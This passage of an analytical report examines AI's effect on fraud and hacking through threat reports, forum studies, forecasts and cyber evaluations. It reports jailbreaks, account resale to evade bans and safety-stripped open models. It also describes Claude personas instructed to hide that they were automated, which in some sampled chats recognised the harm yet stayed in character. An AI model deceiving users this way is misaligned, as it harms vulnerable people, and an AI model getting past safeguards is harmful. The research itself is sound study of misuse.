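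Money mules would remain necessary for frauds paid by bank transfer. American banks ask new customers to show identity documents and usually to visit a branch, and they freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Software can write the messages, but it can't easily keep supplying real people who have clean accounts.

### Whether profits can widen the bottleneck

One objection to the fixed cash-out model is that criminals reinvest. If AI gives a gang more victims than its couriers can handle, the gang can hire more couriers.

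Whether AI's savings on persuasion would help gangs recruit many more mules depends on what persuasion cost before. Stolen passwords, for example, sold for 5% of the account balance or less, so a gang that bought one kept at least 95% before paying its mule. If AI made passwords free, the gang's share would rise by at most about 5%, which adds little to what it can offer mules. There was already a huge surplus of passwords, and if higher commissions could have attracted many more mules at a profit, gangs had every reason to offer them before AI.

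Romance fraud is different because persuasion takes a lot of labour. Suppose a $10,000 payment costs $4,000 in wages for the people writing the messages and $1,000 in commission to a mule, leaving the gang $5,000. If AI cuts the wages to $400, the gang can double the mule's commission and keep $7,600. In that case the objection is right, and the fixed-capacity model would hold only until the higher commission brought in more mules.

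AI could also increase the supply of mules more directly, by making them easier to recruit. Many mules are themselves victims of deception, as the account owner in the Missouri case was, and Florêncio and Herley suggest that recruiting them may be the main crime. If AI makes it easier to deceive a grandmother, it presumably makes it easier to deceive someone who is looking for work. Banks can limit the effect by freezing accounts quickly, since a mule whose account is frozen is of no further use, but there is still good reason not to treat the supply of mules as independent of AI.

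Past attempts to restrict payment processing had mixed results. Four months after the spam study, many sellers were still using the same banks. About two-thirds of those that had switched had moved to another bank on the original list, and the rest had all moved to the same new one. This suggests that access to banks was a bottleneck that even profitable businesses struggled to widen. Later, when investigators began making test purchases to identify the accounts behind counterfeit shops, the shops' processors built systems to block these orders while letting real customers through, according to McCoy in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*.

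Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that customers paid to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to follow. vDOS could still receive money, but its customers' reluctance to use Bitcoin now limited it.

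Investment scammers have largely overcome that reluctance by spending weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for cryptocurrency. In these scams, better persuasion also increases the capacity of the payment stage, so the fixed-capacity model is least reliable for the type of fraud that costs Americans the most.

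## Tracking how offenders and defenders adapt

Any value of *m* applies to one moment. Offenders need time to learn what AI is good for, banks and AI companies need time to respond, and offenders then change their methods again. Four kinds of evidence can show some of this adaptation as it happens, and each leaves out different people.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
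| AI companies' threat reports | What offenders asked a model to do | Users of other models, and offenders nobody detected |
| Criminal forums | What offenders want, sell and complain about | Closed groups, and successful offenders with no reason to post |
| Police and court cases | Who did it, how, and what victims lost | Offenders nobody caught |
| Blockchain tracing | How much money reached a gang's wallets, and when | Payments by bank transfer, and how the gang persuaded its victims |

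Police and court records come closest to showing a whole crime, since investigators can examine a seized computer alongside bank statements. But they become available late, and they overrepresent offenders who were careless or lived within reach of the police.

Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment, so an analyst could use blockchain tracing to compare the earnings of gangs whose wallets paid for an AI service with those of gangs whose wallets didn't. The first group would probably earn more even if AI didn't help them, because richer gangs spend more on everything, including AI.

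### What AI companies have found

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, Cambodia. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages, and generate images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also used it for office work, such as recording their workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some workers were there by force.

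Scammers did all of these things before chatbots existed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian scam network that was trying to make its existing work faster and more accurate and had not built new workflows around AI. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which recruitment scammers pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to make it sound like a native speaker's.

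The clearest sign of something newer is a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A company based in China ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people in the United States. Users paid to keep chatting once they had used up a message quota. The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls.

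Claude sent about 2.4 million messages in those two weeks. A worker typing one message a minute for twelve hours a day would have sent about 10,000, so the same output would have taken more than 230 people. The company still needed some gig workers, and there was roughly one real profile for every three AI personas. The workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which convinced doubters that the app was genuine. The company had organised the business around AI and hired people for what the AI couldn't do. Paying people to flirt on dating sites is not new, and Anthropic found no new technique for misusing a model.

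Neither case gives a value for *m*. Anthropic didn't report how much the dating apps earned. OpenAI doesn't know how much the Cambodian network stole, though messages from the network's members suggest that it may have dealt with hundreds of targets and that some of those targets lost thousands of dollars.

Google's reports contain less about scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, describes a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI, but it is mainly about hacking. The closest overlap with fraud is phishing, and in February Google (2026) reported that offenders were using AI to create "super-realistic" phishing scams. The realism of a message doesn't show how many more people it deceives.

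Companies see only the offenders they detect among their own users. OpenAI began its Cambodian investigation after a lead from WhatsApp and might otherwise have missed the network. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse". An increase in the number of cases could mean more offenders or just better detection.

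Companies could estimate how many scam networks they miss by comparing their lists, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one company finds 40 networks and another finds 50, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200. This assumes that either company could have found any network and that they searched independently. In practice they share leads, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

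### What criminals tell each other

The largest study of criminal forums reached a less dramatic conclusion than the threat reports. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI-related terms. They analysed about 3,200 of them closely and later extended the study to July 2026. They found plenty of interest in AI but patchy adoption. Forum members mostly used it for activities that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. The study found no market for AI tools that automate cash-out, which fits the view that AI doesn't help much with that stage.

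Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised criminal chatbots with names like WormGPT, usually as models that would answer any question. Many forum members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the products helped beginners learn or build working tools. In 2024, the apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, a model anyone could download. They said people could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). The product soon left the market. Hughes and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found that 212 services selling jailbroken models relied on only eight underlying systems.

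A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, examined a single forum, Dread, on the anonymity network Tor. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments made in nine fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.3%, mentioned AI, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. The money laundering community had five mentions and the banking community had three. The names of criminal chatbots appeared 109 times in all.

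Sundriyal and colleagues emphasise that AI first came up in the bank community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community after 27 months. They suggest that monitoring the hacking discussions could therefore give early warning of what fraudsters will do. However, the bank community mentioned AI only three times and the laundering community five times, so the dates of the first mentions are mostly chance. Both communities are small, but if they had mentioned AI as often as the other non-hacking communities, there would have been about 10 mentions in the bank community and 16 in the laundering one. The two communities therefore probably do discuss AI less, but the delays are too uncertain to use in a forecast.

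Counting mentions also misses some AI use. A scammer who asks ChatGPT to correct her English has no reason to mention it, and the published list of search terms doesn't include the word "AI" by itself. Counts can overstate use too, because people talk about tools they never use.

A decline in discussion of a method can mean that people moved on to something else or that they had learned what they needed. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and that talk of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. Talk of using AI to write articles in bulk also declined, but they suggest that this may be because the method worked and people no longer needed advice. Counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to read the threads.

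The forums are open to anyone, so the study can't show what closed groups do. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful tool would have created a visible market for copies, add-ons and guides. This is a good argument about tools that offenders would want to sell, but a weaker one about tools that a gang built for itself, as the dating-app company did, because the gang would gain nothing by telling its competitors.

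### How long adoption takes

The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and offenders using it routinely. Both dates are hard to observe. A first reported case shows only that someone has used the capability. Evidence of routine use usually appears after that use began, so it gives only an upper limit on the lag.

Two impersonation cases show the difficulty of tracking adaptation, because both made the news for being unusual. The first voice-clone fraud to get wide press coverage, against a British energy company, happened in 2019. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers to several accounts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that the offenders made the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings.

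*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), an early survey from Google DeepMind, is also based on news reports. Marchal, Xu and colleagues collected 191 cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, most of which involved easily available tools that needed little technical skill. They warned that the press tends to overlook covert or less harmful uses, so the survey reflects what attracted attention in that period.

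| Capability | Starting point | Later evidence | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translating messages | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | By 2025, all 34 scam insiders asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work | At most about three years |
| Automated romantic conversation | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | One company reaches 25,000 people in two weeks, April 2026 | About three and a half years for this company; unknown for others |
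| Cloned voices | First widely reported fraud, 2019 | Many Americans have encountered such calls, but the FBI recorded only about $5 million in losses to family-distress calls in 2025 | Unclear |
| Live fake video | Hong Kong case, early 2024 | The dating-app company still pays people to make video calls, April 2026 | Probably more than two years |

How long offenders take to adopt an AI tool depends on how well it fits their existing work and how much the alternative costs, as well as on how good the tool is. A scammer can start using a chatbot to polish messages in an afternoon without changing anything else about the operation. Voice cloning takes preparation for each victim, since imitating a grandson requires a recording of him and his grandmother's phone number. Live deepfake video has to work smoothly for minutes at a time, and a gang can hire a person to appear on camera instead.

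### Organised groups and lone offenders

The forums mostly suggest that AI helps experienced members more than beginners, although people often expect the reverse because AI supplies skills that beginners lack. Experienced members told newcomers that they needed to understand code before AI could help them write it, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful. In 2023, one member guessed that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer would fail, because the company behind it had spent heavily on advertising and fake followers. An experienced member who sold intimate content under a false identity described cloning a voice in real time and occasionally faking a live video call. That person had built up the business over time and reinvested the earnings in equipment and software.

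Organised groups have the money and staff to fit AI into a larger operation. The dating-app company used one model for conversation, a smaller one to suggest replies to its human workers and moderate photos, and a third to make profile pictures. But organised groups already had cheap labour, and AI hasn't clearly replaced it. Some members of the Cambodian network used ChatGPT to write job advertisements for "chatters", offering flights, meals and accommodation. The network probably wouldn't have needed to recruit more people to write messages if a chatbot could do the whole job.

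A modest percentage gain for a large group can cause more losses than a large one for an individual. If AI adds 20% to the income of a compound that steals $10 million a year, victims lose another $2 million. If it takes a lone scammer from $20,000 to $200,000, they lose another $180,000. Evidence from forums is mostly about lone scammers, but most losses probably come from large groups.

### What offenders do when something stops working

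The effect of banning an offender's AI account depends on what the offender does next. Suppose a gang would steal $100,000 a month without AI, $130,000 with a freely downloadable model and $150,000 with the best commercial one. A permanent ban from the commercial model costs the gang only $20,000 a month, because it can switch to the free model. If it gets a new account after three days, the ban costs it $2,000 in total.

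New accounts are easy to find. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot services, and requests for help evading bans. The dating-app company got its access through Chinese resellers that supplied and rotated accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it traced to the company, and many of the others were already vulnerable to its general measures against fake accounts. In an unrelated case involving biological research, the operator of a reselling platform returned within days of a ban and later sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. However, since January 2026, forum members have increasingly complained about sellers who take money for access to Claude and never provide it.

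Forum members have found it harder over time to get chatbots to help with openly criminal requests. From late 2024, jailbreaks for the main chatbots usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some members turned to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded. Hughes and colleagues report that these models were slower and much less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Those drawbacks may not matter much for fraud, since translating a romantic message doesn't require the best model. It doesn't require a jailbreak either, because the request looks innocent. The capability gap also narrows as open-weight models improve, and removing their safety training makes them more likely to help.

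Offenders can also switch to a different type of fraud. The Cambodian network ran several types at once, often combining them, so it could move staff from one to another with little retraining. Bank checks on account names hindered impersonation much more than investment fraud, so an analyst who looked only at impersonation would overstate what the checks had achieved. Total fraud across all types is a better measure, although it also includes changes unrelated to the checks.

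### How quickly defenders respond

After a case like the one in Hong Kong, a company can quickly require staff to confirm large transfers by ringing a colleague on a known number. The hard part is noticing that the old check no longer works. Ferrara argues that many institutions still rely on proofs that used to be hard to fake, such as a familiar voice or a plausible document. Industry-wide rules take much longer to put in place, as the delay in applying Australia's scam-prevention law shows.

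AI companies are somewhere in between. Google uses automated classifiers, protections built into its models, and account bans. Such measures work best when a request looks harmful, and the dating-app company's requests didn't. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Detecting this kind of fraud requires looking at accounts and businesses as well as messages. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies, but by then the apps had reached at least 25,000 people.

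Hughes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safeguards have an effect, because they add enough cost and effort to stop many schemes from growing. They suggest measuring this effect by the price of services that get around safeguards, which should stay above zero if the safeguards are working and rise as they improve. In 2023, for example, one forum member was charging $1 each for fake nude images of real women, a service that would have no customers if every model produced such images on request. Analysts could track the price of resold chatbot accounts in the same way, though prices also depend on demand.

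Potential victims adapt too. Romance scammers on the forums say people have become warier of automated messages, and some lonely people now talk to companion chatbots instead of strangers. One member advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and to charge more. A full estimate of AI's effect on romance fraud would have to subtract the victims scammers lose in these ways.

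### Why early evidence can mislead in both directions

A study done soon after a tool appears will probably understate its eventual effect, because few offenders are using it yet. The average effect across all offenders is

average uplift = *a* × (*m* − 1)

where *a* is the share who have adopted the tool, assuming that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise take similar amounts. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the result can change.

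| Stage | Share using the tool (*a*) | Takings ratio for users (*m*) | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Middle | 70% | 1.5 | 35% |
| Late | 90% | 1.2 | 18% |

By the late stage, families have learned to call the grandson back and banks have improved their checks, so each user gains less. An analyst who measured the effect early would expect 10%, about half the long-run figure, while one who measured it in the middle would expect 35%, about twice the long-run figure.

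Competition between offenders reduces the advantage they get from AI, as better defences do. The first gang to send fluent messages stands out from rivals who write badly, but the advantage shrinks once everyone does it. Hughes and colleagues saw this among people who fill websites with text to earn advertising money. Earnings per page fell, partly because Google began showing its own AI summaries, so these people used AI to produce even more pages. By 2026, forum members were treating AI help with coding as normal, and many were finishing projects they couldn't sell.

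Other changes could push *m* up, since models are improving and offenders are learning to reorganise their work around them, as the dating-app company did. Except for one case of illicit copying, the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved models weaker than its most capable ones.

Scam compounds already seem to use chatbots widely for writing and translation, so the larger uncertainty there is how much victims and defenders will adjust. Fully automated conversations and live fake video are probably at an earlier stage, and today's evidence is more likely to understate their eventual effect. If AI took over most of the work of building trust with victims, the compounds should stop advertising for chatters, and researchers could see this in public job advertisements well before it showed up in complaints.

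## Checking earlier forecasts of AI-enabled fraud

People have been forecasting AI-enabled fraud since at least 2018, so some of their forecasts are old enough to check. Few forecasters made this easy. They said that something "could" happen, often without a date or a quantity, so a reader who knows the outcome can easily choose an interpretation that makes the forecaster look wise or foolish.

Before looking at the outcome, a fair scorer settles what the forecast predicted, by when, and against which baseline. If the wording allows two readings, both need a score. A date alone isn't enough. In 2025, the journalist Jamie Bartlett expected criminals to work out how to use AI within 12 to 18 months. That period is over, but Bartlett named no measure of success. The forecast looks right if judged by the dating-app company that ran thousands of AI personas in April 2026, but wrong if judged by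 the patchy adoption on criminal forums.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. They said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and they expected the threats to grow only if defences did not keep up.

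Brundage and colleagues' main argument about fraud was that AI could reduce the labour it requires. Spear phishing works better than bulk phishing, but someone has to choose the target, research their contacts and write a plausible message. If AI did part of this work, more people could attempt it, existing offenders could do more of it, and people who had not been worth the effort would become worthwhile targets. Offenders might not need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues also expected convincing imitations of people's voices, chatbots that win trust through long conversations and, perhaps eventually, impostors on video calls.

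Nearly all of these have since appeared. The first widely reported voice-clone fraud came a year later, and scammers now routinely translate with ChatGPT. The fake video meeting in Hong Kong was in early 2024. ChatGPT came out less than three months before the five-year forecast period ended, and the experiment showing that AI could match human experts' phishing emails at a cost of a few cents each was in 2024. The forecast was therefore roughly correct about when cheap spear phishing would become possible, but routine use came later.

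Its scale is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues made one countable prediction, that spear phishing would become more common relative to other phishing. The FBI doesn't publish separate figures for the two, and its total for phishing is a poor substitute. In the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, phishing complaints rise from about 115,000 in 2019 to more than 320,000 in 2021, before chatbots were widely available. By 2025 they had fallen to 191,561, apparently in part because of changes in recording. Judged by this total, the forecast would have looked right in 2021 and wrong in 2025, and neither result would have had much to do with AI.

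Business email compromise is a better proxy for targeted fraud, because it usually takes some knowledge of the target. Complaints about it rose 24% between 2021 and 2025, while complaints of all kinds rose 19%, which is a very small shift towards targeted fraud.

### OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first because it feared misuse. It listed four examples: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It gave no date, scale or baseline for any of them.

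If the list was a forecast about GPT-2 itself, it was wrong. OpenAI released the full model nine months later. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that the company had seen people on public forums discussing misuse, including for spam and phishing, but had found no evidence that anyone had gone further. They attributed the discussions to press coverage and noted that they had declined by mid-May. They concluded that threats from less skilled offenders were "not as immediate as we previously thought". The correction was unusually frank, although it also supported the company's decision to release the model.

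The forecast is much closer to what happened if it was about language models in general. Offenders did start using them for impersonation and phishing, but several years later. Because the forecast gave no date, it is unclear whether it was early or correct.

Solaiman and colleagues also explained why misuse had not arrived, and their reasons hold up well. The model still needed a lot of human oversight to produce convincing messages consistently. OpenAI had reported in February that even on familiar topics only about half of the samples were reasonable, so an offender would have had to read them all. Building the model into a working operation would also be slow. And online platforms catch abuse partly through signals other than wording, such as how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues expected misuse to become more likely once someone offered an easy public interface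 for producing text in bulk, but said it was hard to predict when that would happen. ChatGPT, which fits that description fairly well, came out three years later.

The GPT-2 episode can't show whether holding the model back prevented any fraud. Another group had published a similar model before OpenAI released the full version, so the lack of misuse was probably due more to GPT-2's weaknesses than to the delay.

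### A ranking of future crimes

In February 2019, the same month as the GPT-2 announcement, 31 people from universities, government, the police and business attended a workshop at University College London. They rated crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years on four scales: harm, profit for the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers then combined the ratings:

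threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime could therefore rank high only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging. Audio and video impersonation ranked first among 18 categories. One example, a fraudster posing on a video call as the child of elderly parents to get access to their money, closely resembles the family-distress call. Tailored phishing was also among the six crimes of most concern.

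The workshop's ranking runs to 2034, so it is too early for a final judgment. Measured by money lost, its order looks doubtful so far. The FBI put 2025 losses to family-distress calls at about $5 million, against $632 million for AI-related investment fraud. The workshop gave only a middling rank to "snake oil", the sale of fake AI products, although imaginary AI trading programs may account for a good part of that $632 million. But impersonation also helps to sell fake investments, through videos of celebrities. The participants also counted damage to public trust as harm, and complaints to the FBI do not measure that.

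### Official warnings

Two warnings from 2024 show why official statements are hard to score. In March, the US Treasury said that banks' existing ways of managing risk "may not be adequate" for new AI technologies. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), by 75 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in May. Its summary includes scams among the harms that malicious use of AI can cause, and lists AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as risks that could emerge as the technology advances.

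Both statements were reasonable, but it's hard to think of anything that could have proved them wrong. A single AI-written scam would make the statement about scams true. This is not a serious fault, since warnings are meant to get people to prepare, but an analyst shouldn't count either statement as a successful forecast.

A warning that could be proved wrong might say that AI-related losses reported to the FBI would exceed $1.5 billion in 2026. Nobody could have made such a forecast in 2024, because the FBI's annual report first included AI-related crime in the figures for 2025, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Even this forecast would be flawed, since the FBI counts mentions of AI, so publicity about AI scams would raise the number.

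### Deloitte's $40 billion

The easiest forecast to check comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte rated each of the FBI's 26 crime types for exposure to generative AI. It then used past trends and the judgement of its fraud specialists to assign growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The $40 billion seems to be the top of the range, since Deloitte also says "as much as" $40 billion. Biometric Update reports a conservative figure of about $22 billion.

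Deloitte's starting figure matches the $12.35 billion in total losses for the 26 crime types in the FBI's report for 2023. That total includes ransomware, harassment and threats of violence, as well as all fraud committed without AI, so it does not measure AI fraud. Deloitte could not have taken an AI-only figure from the same data because the FBI had no tag for AI that year.

Going from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years requires steady growth of

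(40 ÷ 12.3)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 34% a year

Deloitte gives the annual growth rate as 32%, which would lead to only $37 billion. The table compares the 34% path with the losses victims reported, and with a simple alternative that starts from the same figure and grows 30% a year, roughly the rate between 2015 and 2020.

| Year | Deloitte's path | Reported to the FBI | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
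| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion | $20.8 billion |
| 2026 | $29.8 billion | | $27.0 billion |
| 2027 | $40.0 billion | | $35.1 billion |

Deloitte's forecast path was almost exact for 2024 and 6% too high for 2025. It was 9% too high for 2025 if losses are instead calculated by adding up the separate crime types, as the starting figure apparently was, which gives $20.3 billion. From the reported 2025 total, losses would have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027 to reach $40 billion, but they are within about 5% of Deloitte's conservative figure for 2027. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) covered the 2025 totals in April 2026, so the 2027 totals should be available around April 2028.

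Deloitte's forecast of total losses has done well so far, but the 30% column, which doesn't account for AI, was closer for 2025. That column also reaches $35 billion by 2027, so most of Deloitte's $40 billion could come from the old trend continuing. Extending the 22% growth that the FBI reported for 2023 would have given only about $18 billion for 2025.

An accurate forecast of total losses doesn't show that the forecaster was right about AI's effect, because the total includes losses that would have happened without AI. If those losses had grown by 30% a year, they would have reached $20.8 billion in 2025, and AI would have added almost nothing to reach the $20.9 billion that victims reported. At 15% a year, they would have reached $16.3 billion, and AI would have added $4.6 billion. Deloitte's forecast of the total would be equally accurate in either case. Testing its beliefs about AI's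 effect would require its forecast of losses without AI and an estimate of what those losses would have been.

Some readers took the $40 billion as a forecast of fraud committed with AI. On that reading, the path's $22.2 billion for 2025 is about 25 times the $893 million in complaints that mention AI, and more than twice the weak upper bound of $8.9 billion. Whether the forecast is nearly right or far too high therefore depends on what the reader thinks it measures.

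Deloitte's forecast for business email compromise, a crime it said generative AI might worsen, was much less accurate. Its aggressive scenario put losses at about $11.5 billion by 2027. Growth at a constant rate from $2.95 billion in 2023 would have brought them to $5.8 billion in 2025, but the FBI recorded $3.05 billion. (Deloitte's wording could also mean a running total, but that reading is implausible because four years at the 2023 level would already come to $11.8 billion.) The overall total stayed close to Deloitte's path largely because investment fraud nearly doubled.

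### Which kinds of reasoning did best

| Forecast | Form of the crime | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Right | Right on what became possible, early on routine use | Untestable with complaint data |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right for later models | Wrong for GPT-2, otherwise undated | None given |
| London workshop, 2019 | Right | Open until 2034 | Order doubtful if measured in money |
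| Official warnings, 2024 | Right, but could hardly have been wrong | Undated | None given |
| Deloitte, 2024 | Doubtful on business email compromise | Close so far on total losses | Close on total losses, too high on business email compromise, untestable on AI's part |

The forecasters were most accurate about the form the crime would take. Part of this success was likely by chance, because someone who lists 18 possible crimes will probably get a few right. Brundage and colleagues deserve more credit because they worked out which task would become easier and who would then find it worth doing. From this they correctly predicted that AI would help with language, research and impersonation. They could not use the same reasoning to predict how much money offenders would make, because that also depends on the tasks that stayed difficult.

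The best way to forecast timing was to watch what offenders were doing and ask what obstacles they faced, as Solaiman and colleagues did. This method works only over short periods. Solaiman and colleagues could tell in 2019 that misuse was not imminent, but not when it would begin.

The forecasters differed in how much they considered bottlenecks. Brundage and colleagues treated skilled labour as the limit on spear phishing. They also suggested that criminals might use AI to automate payment processing, though there is little sign of this on the forums. Solaiman and colleagues named several obstacles that better text would not remove. The London workshop considered whether a crime was achievable, but none of its four scales measured how often an offender could repeat it. Participants rated impersonation lower on profit than on the other scales because they expected individuals to be easier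 targets than institutions. The small losses to family-distress calls fit that judgement.

In describing its method, Deloitte mentioned no limit on how much money offenders can collect. It argued that AI would let them target more victims at once with the same resources, which is a claim about attempts. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about business email compromise rose 15% but losses rose only 3%, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. Other explanations are possible, but that is what one would expect if offenders were making more attempts while banks still stopped many of the largest payments. In March 2023, for example, an organisation working on a construction project in New York reported losing $50 million to this kind of fraud. The FBI alerted the banks, which froze about $46 million of the money.

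## Testing the fraud findings on cyberattacks

Hacking is a good first test of whether the lessons from fraud apply elsewhere. It is digital and happens every day, and many hackers want money, so they face some of the same practical problems as fraudsters. There are also plenty of records, although most are counts of software flaws and break-ins rather than victims' losses.

The fraud record would lead one to expect four things:

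1. AI first helps people who already commit the crime, mainly by making familiar work faster and cheaper.
2. Later stages limit the gain, as the shortage of money mules did for password thieves.
3. Offenders take years to adopt a capability as routine, so visible harm arrives slowly.
4. Totals change gradually enough that the old trend gives a decent forecast.

### How good models have become at hacking

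The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the large test of AI's help with fraud, also tests whether models can hack. In its simpler exercises, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, solved them 73% of the time.

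AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10.

AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of that longest task was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because its set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and these models solved nearly all of them.

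The largest change came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The article also notes that the task was easier because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

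The outside research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). On that index, Mythos Preview is an estimated 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Estimates of AI's effect on fraud face the same counterfactual problem. Epoch's best evidence on this problem comes from curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI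 tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it.

### Why ability can jump

An attack on a company network takes a series of steps, and failing at any one can end it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing a 32-step attack is *p*³².

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
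| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 98% is a modest improvement, but it takes the model from almost always failing the whole attack to completing it about half the time. Real attacks are messier, because a model can back up and try another route, and some steps are much harder than others. Still, the table shows how steady progress can look sudden when only complete success counts.

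This can't account for all of Mythos Preview's lead, because some scores in Epoch's index include credit for partial progress. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Fraud has stages too, and small gains at several of them multiply. But fraudsters were already completing every stage before AI, so better messages improved an ability they had. A model that can break into a company network gives a new ability to a criminal who could not do so at all.

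### What the tests say about uplift

AISI's tests and Epoch's index measure what a model can do alone. Neither compares people who attack a network with AI to people who attack it with ordinary tools, so neither measures uplift.

They do allow a rough guess. A beginner's chance of taking over Zero Energy unaided is presumably close to zero, so almost all of any success would be uplift. An expert would mainly save time. If an expert charged $100 an hour (an invented rate), 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000, compared with about $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on a harder network. Most fraudsters could not save nearly that much with AI, but the comparison leaves out the risk of being caught. AISI's early networks had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

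The Last Ones also leaves out the beginning and end of a real crime, since it starts after the attacker has got inside the network and stops before they have made any money. Getting inside is often the purpose of a phishing email, and the trials found AI about as good at phishing as human experts and far cheaper.

### Intrusions that AI ran

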